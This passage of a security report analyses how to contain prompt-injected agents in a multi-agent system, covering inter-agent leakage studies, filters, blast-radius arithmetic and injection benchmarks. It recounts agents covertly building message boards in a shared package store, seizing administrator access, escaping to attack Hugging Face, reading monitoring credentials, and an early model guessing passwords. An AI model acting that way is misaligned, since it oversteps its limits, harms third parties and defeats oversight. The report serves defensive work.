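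The gate can remove most of the information in timing and order by collecting requests, sorting them and releasing them at fixed times, although coding workers will then wait longer for their answers. It can't remove the 2 bits in the field without removing the choice of manual, but a rate limit can slow the leak. At 20 requests a day, sending the whole key takes six days, and if the firm replaces the key every day, the attacker gets 40 bits of each key.

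Limits like these protect long secrets much better than short ones. A single request can reveal whether a supermarket chain is about to cancel its contract, because the answer is only one bit. The calculation also covers only one gate, so it leaves out the capacity added by any store that both teams can write to, such as a shared software package repository.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also pass on confidential data when nobody has asked them to. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports that a scheduling agent in a healthcare system produced a harmless appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in a message to another agent.

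One benchmark contains 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a set of confidential fields, typically 29, but required only about three of them. Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A leak meant that a field the task didn't require appeared somewhere.

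| Where the data appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased them across the system as a whole. In 41.7% of paired runs, the output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained leaked data. These runs made up about three-fifths of the two-agent runs that leaked anything, and an auditor who read only the outputs would have missed all of these leaks.

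These rates use a strict standard that counts a field as leaked even if it only reached another agent in the same system. The models were also fairly old, and their leak rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in its internal messages in 28.1% of runs, and Mistral Large did so in 96.2%. But all five models leaked more in messages than in outputs. Attacks made little difference to the rate for messages, which was 69.3% in tasks without an attack and 66.3% in those with the strongest attacks.

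Filters on the final output did not protect the messages between agents, because those messages never passed through them. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied a filter to messages and memory in 120 tasks, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter removed data that another agent legitimately needed.

*AgentLeak* tested only pairs of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, took 485 of its tasks and varied the arrangement, adding agents that had no right to the confidential data. They watched seven channels: final outputs, messages, tool requests, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. The main experiment used the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a framework (software for coordinating agents). With no adversary present, the added agents received protected data in these shares of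 the tasks:

| Arrangement | Number of agents | Data reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and worker | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4, 7 and 10 | 45.6%, 44.1% and 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 0% to 52.2%. The higher figure comes from hierarchies with a simulated internal adversary, but the table shows that almost all of the rise happened without one, because agents doing their normal jobs told other agents too much. The 0% is true by definition, because a two-agent system has no added agents to receive data. A forbidden disclosure occurred in between 60.6% and 62.8% of tasks in every arrangement, including the two-agent one, so extra agents mainly changed who received the data. By another of the paper's measures, data reached an unauthorised recipient in 84.3% of tasks even with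 two agents. The two measures are hard to reconcile, so the differences between arrangements are more informative than the levels.

Hierarchies aren't always the worst choice. With AutoGen, a different framework, the linked arrangements did worst, at up to 37.5%, compared with up to 24.7% for the hierarchy. The model also mattered. Across the larger arrangements, GPT-5-mini passed data to added agents in 57.1–65.8% of tasks, compared with 9.3–11.5% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

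In a separate test of eight frameworks with the same model and tasks, leakage ranged from 0.29% with Google's ADK to 43.38% with AutoGen. Four frameworks were above 20% and four below 1%. Ogundoyin and Ikram didn't isolate the reason for this split, but they did compare hierarchies in two of the leakier frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph. In AutoGen, data reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when at least one added agent was a direct neighbour of the agent that first held the data, and in 2.8% when all of them were further away. In LangGraph, distance made no clear difference (55.9% and 60.3%). They suggest that data spreads in AutoGen only if agents repeat it in each new message, which they sometimes fail to do, whereas LangGraph keeps it in a shared state that later agents can read. If so, a gate on messages between teams will achieve little while both teams share the same state.

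When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the exchange disclosed protected data 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for other kinds of turn. These turns were scripted, so they may be less common in real systems, but a gate could reasonably block such questions.

When teams accidentally share data, an attacker has more to steal. If the records team includes a customer's full file in a message, an injected worker that receives it can leak data its own login would not have let it read.

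### Filters and labels

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built RECONS, a filter that looks for protected values in each message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes any that the recipient may not have. In 405 held-out test tasks, RECONS reduced the share of forbidden values reaching an unauthorised recipient from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every value the detector found, regardless of recipient, reduced the share to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that the policy allowed, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

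The comparison of permitted disclosures uses 303 cases from only 10 tasks. A simpler version of RECONS, which used one list of permitted fields for all recipients, preserved all 303 and let through 29.81% of the forbidden values. Taking the recipient into account therefore made little difference in this test, though it seems sensible in principle.

Detection was a much bigger problem. The detector had missed 95.5% of the forbidden values that got past RECONS. It did worst with information that has no fixed format, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and 55.7% of that information got through. *AgentLeak* found the same difficulty. Of the leaks it detected, 82% were paraphrases, which a search for card numbers or similar patterns would miss.

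Labels stay with data even when an agent paraphrases it, so the system doesn't have to recognise sensitive text. In FIDES, conventional code checks the labels before every tool call. One rule permits an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another permits data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, but by the researchers' count, none succeeded with label checks. But they had marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use, and a firm can't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the wording of a result. At the wholesaler, a false amount in a correctly handled invoice would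 be such an attack.

The label checks stopped agents from completing many legitimate tasks. In the benchmark's banking tasks, with no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without the checks and 37.5% with them. FIDES, which uses references to keep untrusted text away from the planner, completed 52.5% with the checks on. Many of these tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule against untrusted influence forbids. A stronger model, o1, handled references better, so newer models may narrow the gap for other tasks.

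Labels also don't stop every leak. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and when. The order and timing of the wholesaler's requests create the same problem, and the same remedies apply here.

An easier alternative is to tell the model to respect confidentiality. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a careful version of this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their instructions required a personal assistant to verify identity and obtain consent before answering any request for information. Attacks the designers had anticipated obtained 1.9–3.0% of the protected items, but new attacks obtained 43.8–75.6%, partly by presenting the request as joint work on a shared document. The assistant didn't recognize this as a request for information, so it never started the consent procedure.

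The researchers' own system, FLOWSEAL, labels records by where they came from, and a program outside the model inspects every attempt to write or share. It kept leakage to 3.3% or less across eight attacks and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The tests excluded prompt injection. FLOWSEAL still relies on a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. That model sees only the record and the message, so the attacker can't argue with it in conversation.

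Filters still have a practical advantage because a firm can add them to a system whose inner workings it can't change. Labels have to follow data through every tool and memory, which software bought from a vendor may not allow. The wholesaler could use labels wherever it controls the path and filter any remaining free text.

For example, the gate between records and replies might block everything from the customer database by default, because that data arrives marked as confidential. One written exception would let through the delivery postcode for the order that the replies worker is handling. The gate itself would look up the postcode in the database by order number, so a records worker compromised by prompt injection couldn't substitute another customer's postcode or add a sentence after it.

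## How much damage one injected worker can still do

Even behind a well-built gate, an injected worker can do anything its team is allowed to do, and it usually has a small chance of getting other actions past the checks. The wholesaler can roughly estimate both to help decide what to fix first.

### Reach and expected loss

The system can be drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each worker, data store, tool and exit (a route out of the firm, such as outgoing e-mail) is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if an attacker who controls the first could read the second, change it, or feed it text that might take it over. A worker's blast radius is every point an attacker could reach from it by following the arrows.

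In the flat deployment, data can flow from the e-mail worker to the shared memory and from there to the payments worker. The e-mail worker can therefore reach the payment queue, even though the two workers never exchange messages. In the six-team plan, the gate from intake to payments is one-way, so an injected intake worker can affect a payments worker, but an injected payments worker can't affect an intake worker.

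The graph can also show that a worker can reach more than its list of permissions suggests. The research worker has no access to the firm's data, but a path leads from it to the coding workers, then to the firm's software, and then to every system that runs that software. If a person reviews each change before release, that review is one of the firm's most important boundaries.

The arrows should show everything each login permits, including routes that nobody normally uses, because an agent may find them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on safety tests, published with the model in July 2026) describes an early version that accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation. Without being told to by an attacker, it tried common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open.

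Reach shows only what is possible. To estimate the loss, the firm also needs probabilities:

expected loss = p × Σ q(v) × L(v)

p is the chance that an injection takes over the starting worker in a given period, q(v) is the chance that the compromise then reaches point v, and L(v) is the loss there. The Σ adds up the results for every point within reach. The sum is valid even if one event exposes several stores, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. But it assumes that the losses themselves add up, which isn't true of two halves of a password, for example.

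If only one path leads to point v, the attacker's chance of reaching it, q(v), is the product of the chances of each step along that path. Extra paths raise q(v). Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting through a gate and, independently, a 30% chance of getting through a shared memory. The combined chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or 31.4%, so tightening the gate would barely reduce it until the firm secured the memory.

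### The wholesaler in numbers

This example uses only invented inputs and is simpler than the six-team plan. It treats the e-mail workers as one team that holds the records of 400 customers with open queries. The customer database holds 200,000 other records. Each month, there is a 6% chance that an injection takes over an e-mail worker. The loss is the number of records exposed.

| Design | Σ q × L | Expected loss (p = 0.06) | Most that one compromise can expose |
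|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 200,400 | 12,024 | 200,400 |
| Sealed team, 2% chance of passing the gate | 400 + 0.02 × 200,000 = 4,400 | 264 | 200,400 |
| The same, with a 50-record cap at the gate | 400 + 0.02 × 50 = 401 | About 24 | 450 |
| Sealed team that shares a credential with the database team | 200,400 | 12,024 | 200,400 |

Sealing the team cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 45. To get the same result from a better model alone, the firm would have to reduce the monthly chance of an injection from 6% to about 0.13%.

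With the cap in place, almost all the remaining loss comes from the team's own 400 records. Halving the number of records the team holds would reduce the loss by 12 records a month, compared with 0.03 for halving the chance of passing the gate. The firm should leave the gate as it is and give each session access to one customer's records, as the egress policy does for the replies worker.

The last row shows how one shared credential can undo all of this. The attacker uses it to log in to the database directly, bypassing the gate's checks and its cap, so the gate's log shows nothing unusual.

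### Why the worst case matters too

With the sealed team and no cap, the wholesaler loses nothing in 94% of months, 400 records in about 5.9%, and all 200,400 in about 0.12%. The expected loss of 264 records is the average of these outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. An insurer with thousands of such clients can plan around that average, but the wholesaler might not survive a month in which it loses all its records.

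The 2% figure also applies only if the attacker gets a single try at the gate. With 100 independent tries, the chance of passing rises to 87% and the expected loss to about 10,400 records, not far below the flat system's. If the gate applies one cap to all requests combined, the expected loss rises only from 24 records to about 27. A fixed limit therefore gives more protection than a low chance of passing when the attacker can keep trying.

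Workers can also fail together. Anthropic warns that a single text planted on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If the wholesaler's three intake workers run on the same model, an e-mail that compromises one will probably compromise the others.

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the damage the model could do too great for release. It expects to release similarly capable models more widely as defenders secure critical systems.

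The worst case alone would be a poor guide, because it makes the sealed team without a cap look no better than the flat system. The wholesaler could first decide the largest loss it could survive, set hard limits that keep the loss from any compromise below that, and then use the average to choose between the remaining designs.

### How often injections succeed

The value of p depends on the model, the job and the number of attempts. The Claude Opus 4.7 figures of 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 came from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

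Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has 28 scenarios based on realistic work. Competitors devised attacks for them, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result, though it tested its own models without their additional safeguards. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) takes the results as evidence that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but says that preventing injection in general remains impossible.

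A firm can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. Single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%. The actual figure is probably lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard task mostly fail.

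Anthropic's tests with adaptive attackers, who refine their attacks as they learn what works, also show how much an attack's success depends on the agent's job. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Operating a graphical screen | Web browsing |
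|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Almost no attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded while it was coding, but almost a third succeeded while it was browsing. A rate as low as 0.56% can also be misleading, because Opus 5 failed at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios when the attacker had 200 attempts at each. The browsing tests allowed only ten attempts per scenario.

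Safeguards around the model lowered these rates further. Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut Opus 5's coding rate to 0.18%. In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.2%.

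The tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the attacks were tuned on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a firm has set up its agents, and each failed attempt may alert the firm.

Models have improved quickly. In the same tests, attacks on coding tasks succeeded about a thirteenth as often against Claude Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. An improvement of that size cuts the expected loss by the same factor in any of the wholesaler's designs, so it adds to the benefit of containment. Results for earlier models come from tests that differ too much to show a trend. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every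 attack in a coding test, but attackers given 200 attempts in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. But a firm may prefer a cheaper model for simple work such as reading invoices, and most outside text comes in through that work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

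Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the comparison that Anthropic published, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna did best at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic cautions that such rates describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use. The wholesaler could use them to choose a model, but it shouldn't put them into the formula without adjusting them.

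### When the instruction comes through the user

None of these rates covers an employee who is tricked into giving the instruction. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee received an ordinary "can you run this for me?" e-mail with a prompt ready to paste, and Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct prompt injection and says a human contractor would have followed the same script.

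Twenty-five runs of one prompt can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that p can be close to 1 once an employee pastes in a prompt like this. A model that resists text planted in web pages may be no better at spotting one. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models it tested, and the phishing prompt didn't look malicious.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read it. The company then added a canary string, a distinctive marker that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the text. The wholesaler could make the same mistake by pasting a suspicious e-mail into a chat that its agents can read.

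### A test with six agents

There is less evidence about q, the chance that a compromise spreads. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested six agents that worked together to analyse companies' financial filings. An orchestrator directed the other five, which handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. All six had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

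The researchers tried 50 payloads (attack texts) on each of 14 attack routes. Two security researchers wrote the first payloads, templates produced variations, and the team reworked those that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack worked | Success rate by route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions 22%; posing as system text 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% |
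| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%; replies from outside services 44%; tool descriptions 42%; altered fields in tool results 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an answer 36%; imitation system messages 34%; answers long enough to crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%; requests outside the normal chain of delegation 26% | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | Tasks sent to the wrong agent 32%; false results in the final summary 28%; compromised jobs kept running 24% | 28% |

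These rates are too high to use as estimates for current systems, because they come from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and the paper reports only the highest rate among the three for each route. The ranking of the routes may apply to current systems better than the rates do. Documents and other tool outputs were more dangerous than anything a user typed, which supports the wholesaler's decision to isolate its intake team.

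The researchers then tested four defences, separately and together.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
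| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Limiting tool access by role blocked every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, but attacks through messages succeeded as often as before. Those attacks presumably didn't need a forbidden tool. For example, a compliance agent that has been told to approve everything only has to give a false answer.

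The paper's finding that signed messages cut these attacks by 91% is hard to accept. It argues that injected instructions can't forge a signature. However, an injected agent's own messages carry a genuine signature. The record of origin might help if the receiving agent distrusts anything that came from outside text. Otherwise the wholesaler shouldn't expect such a large reduction. It is also odd that the filters made no difference to attacks through messages, since they inspected every message between agents.

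The paper reports an overall success rate of 31.2% without the four defences and 4.2% with them. However, applying the weighting that gives 31.2% to the last row of the table gives 3.2% rather than 4.2%. The difference is small, but it is another reason to treat the results as rough.

The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the filter wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless content, which at the wholesaler would mean one or two of its 60 invoices a day. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the defences could do better than the fixed set of payloads used in the tests.

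### Harm inside a sealed team

Even if every gate, sandbox and proxy works perfectly and keeps a compromise inside the team where it began, the injected worker can still reach everything its own login permits.

An injected worker can still misuse an action it is allowed to take. The replies worker can write only to genuine customers at their stored addresses, but it could tell them all to call the attacker's number for a refund. Many customers would believe the email because it would come from the firm's real address. Fixed templates for routine replies would prevent this but make the answers stiffer. A limit on replies per hour would at least reduce the number of people affected.

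A worker that can write to records can also corrupt them. A coding worker might change how the invoicing program rounds prices, which could go unnoticed for months. Version history would let the firm restore the old code, but somebody would still have to find and correct every invoice sent in the meantime.

A worker's false results can harm other teams without any breach of the boundary, because passing on results is part of its job. An intake worker could mark a complaint about spoiled food as "no action needed", and the gate would accept the label because it is a valid category. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can enter an agent's tool calls even when the agent follows no planted instruction, so a perfect defence against injection wouldn't remove the problem.

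The receiving agent may not notice the error. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of its safety assessment of Opus 5. The review cited internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 could pass on claims from the agents it directed without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include groups of agents in future assessments.

Poisoned memory can still prolong the damage, though only within one team. For example, the payments team's memory might contain a false note saying "this supplier's invoices need no matching order". Anthropic observes that a growing share of what agents read carries over between sessions, including shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, so there are more places where such a note could persist. Anthropic expects more systems will need to check this material each time an agent starts.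 The wholesaler could also delete notes after a week unless a person chooses to keep them.

Finally, an injected worker can waste time and money. It might call the model repeatedly, write enormous reports, or keep a job running after it should have ended, while genuine invoices wait in the queue. This is the easiest of these harms to limit, because the firm can set a maximum time and budget for each task and have a program outside the worker stop the worker when it reaches either one.

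### Why egress limits protect secrecy better than integrity

Limits on outbound traffic work well against theft because stolen data has to leave the firm before an outsider can use it. If the firm blocks every direct route from a team to the outside, the expected loss from direct theft by that team falls to zero. The expected loss from corrupted records, false payments and bad advice stays the same, because an injected worker can do that harm without contacting anyone outside.

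In the benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%, attackers tried to cause four types of harm: stealing private data, destroying data, taking over a system and making unintended financial transactions. Only data theft is mainly a loss of secrecy. Limits on outbound traffic might hinder a takeover that needs further commands from outside, but they don't stop a worker from deleting files it is allowed to delete.

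Limits on data volume also do less to protect integrity than to prevent theft. Stealing 200,000 records means moving a lot of data, which a cap or a rate limit can slow, but a false payment needs only one wrong number. Because the gate checks invoices against the order's total, false invoices can't cost more than the value of the open orders, however many get through.

The firm can often repair corrupted data by restoring a record from a backup or cancelling a payment that is still in the queue, but it can't take back a customer list once an outsider has it. To prevent harm from corrupted data, the firm has to notice the error before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, but an injected worker may not be as cautious. The firm can instead enforce safeguards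 outside the model, such as holding each payment for a day and keeping backups that no worker can delete.

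## How separate teams become connected in practice

The estimates for a sealed team assume that an attacker can leave it only through the gate, but most systems have other ways out. A bridge is an unintended path between two compartments, or from a compartment to the outside. It usually starts as something useful that two teams share. The wholesaler's engineers might plan four gates and then let all six teams install software from the same package store, because downloading each package once is quicker than downloading it six times.

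The firm can look for bridges by listing everything that each pair of teams has in common.

| What the teams share | What can cross | Why nobody notices | What removes the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service, such as a package store | Messages, altered software, requests to the internet | Every request goes to an approved destination | A separate copy for each team, with no route to the open internet |
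| A credential | Anything the login can reach | The log shows a valid login and can't tell the workers apart | A short-lived credential for each worker |
| A memory or search index | False notes, private text in search results | The text looks like the team's own knowledge | A separate memory and index for each team |
| A file system | Settings and instructions that another agent loads later | Changing files is a coding agent's normal work | Separate folders, with settings stored where no agent can write |
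| A chat channel or log | Planted instructions, confidential details | Staff think of it as a place for people | Agents that read only the channels they need, and logs without raw text |
| A person who copies text | Whatever the person pastes | The text arrives as a user's request | An approved route that is just as quick |
| An old exception | Whatever the exception allowed | Everything still works, so nobody looks at it again | An expiry date |

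### The package store at OpenAI

The best-documented connection so far ran through a package store, an internal server that supplies software to programs without internet access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used one to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

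The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness. Each ran in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact agents on other tasks. They needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package store running Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet and cached them.

The store already connected the agents before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. They could do this with the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the store fetch web pages for them. In late June, they used the shared login and another flaw,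 in how the store renewed logins, to become its administrators.

Heavy use by the agents brought the store down on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. They rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the paths with the known flaw and limited the types of request agents could make. But the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although an alert in June had led other staff to it. As a result, the repair closed a route to administrator rights but left the store shared.

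OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and started a new message board, this time writing messages in the names of folders in the store's cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could do this with only the permissions needed to install packages, because the store wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Agents could also see traces of what others had installed, which showed them that other agents were running at the same time.

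A shared cache makes it hard to let workers read without letting them write. When a worker requests something new, the cache may store the result under the requested name. Any other worker that can list the cache can then read that name, so a request that looks like an ordinary download can carry a message.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. They also sent each other work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that traced back to it.

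The board also made the attack on Hugging Face much larger. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working login tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day, agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and ran their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board at the time. Before the attack ended on 13 July, they had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

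After the attack ended, the store's cache still held material for a signing key, which the store used to prove that logins were genuine. Earlier agents had left the material in a part of the cache that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate test found it and used it to issue themselves an administrator login. In IBM's test, storage that survived between sessions could expose one customer's files to another, while here it allowed agents to gain control of a service.

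OpenAI detected unusual activity that day and connected it with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. It then made much more extensive repairs than it had in early July.

| What the agents shared | How they used it | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| A login to the package store | To post notes and, with a flaw in the store, become administrators | Removed it from new jobs on 5–6 July |
| The package store | As a message board and a route to the internet | Disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, then removed the store from the agents' environment |
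| A web cache, which fetched pages for some research jobs | To reach Hugging Face during the training runs in May | Cut back connections to it and limited high-risk jobs to specific needs |
| Storage that outlived each test | To recover key material left by earlier agents | Began rebuilding the storage and the machines around it |
| The kernel of the machine that ran the store | To escape a container and take over the machine | Required a microVM for all jobs in the environment |

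OpenAI also added a second layer of network restrictions outside the sandbox and began preventing compromised services from changing their own network limits. Blocking such changes matters because, on 19 July, agents had used stolen credentials to create new connections between OpenAI's cloud and the internet. They had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the wholesaler keeps its monitoring credentials where a compromised worker can read them, the worker may be able to interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it.

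### How far the case applies elsewhere

No outsider had injected instructions into these agents, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Their job was to attack software, and many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

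The case is therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would behave this way. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. But most of the remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on a model OpenAI sells, GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards turned off. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

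The case is more informative about boundaries, because a shared store carries messages no matter why an agent writes them. An injected worker could use one in the same way, and an attacker could supply any skill that the worker's model lacked. On 9 July, OpenAI's direct network block stopped an agent from connecting to the internet, but the agent then got out through the store. The failure is a stronger argument against shared services than against limits on outbound traffic.

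The task instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway because they expected it to help the group.

Neither account is complete. Wijk and colleagues examined mainly 7–13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. The two accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI observed no attempt that altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though these all appear to have been small tests. The accounts may describe different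 records, but it would be prudent to record each worker's network requests and commands at a point the worker can't alter.

It is also too early to judge OpenAI's fixes. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

### What a permitted service can reach

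The Cowork file uploads showed that approving a destination also approves the functions it offers. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), from a company that sells software development tools, concludes from the OpenAI incident that any worker able to take over a permitted service gains everything that service can reach. OpenAI's agents couldn't connect to the internet, but the package store could, so they used its connection. The conclusion doesn't depend on the timing, which the two companies describe differently. GitLab, writing before OpenAI's report came out, says the escape took about an hour, while OpenAI traces the use of the store back to the spring.

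At the wholesaler, the replies worker is allowed to request only the status of one order from the order system. If the order system has a flaw that lets a caller run commands on it, a replies worker compromised by injection could use the order system's access, which might include the whole customer database. When the firm graphs what each worker can reach, it therefore has to trace the connections through every service, including those its policy allows the worker to use.

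One of GitLab's four recommendations is to block any route into the package store that a program installing software never uses, such as those for administration, configuration and renewing logins. This would have prevented agents from becoming administrators the way they did in June. OpenAI blocked the routes with the known flaw in early July, and agents found another flaw within days. Allowing only the download routes is probably safer than blocking dangerous routes as people discover them.

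GitLab also advises letting the store connect only to the public registries it copies from. The first outside page that agents reached on 8 July belonged to a bug tracker, which this rule would have blocked. The rule offers less protection when outsiders can publish to an approved registry. On 13 July, agents placed a harmful package in an outside account, made the store fetch it and used it to run code on the store.

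The third recommendation is to monitor the store. Its normal traffic varies little, with short connections, small downloads and few failures. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of an administrative route. At OpenAI, there were many signs of unusual use. The part of the cache with the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million carried the agents' messages and files. Wijk and colleagues inspected a sample of the rest, and less than 5% of it looked like ordinary use.

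Finally, GitLab recommends treating any service an untrusted worker can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet. The wholesaler would then fix flaws in its order system as quickly as flaws in its website, even though no customer can connect to the order system directly. This is more work for a small firm, but it follows from the assumption that an attacker will eventually control one of the workers.

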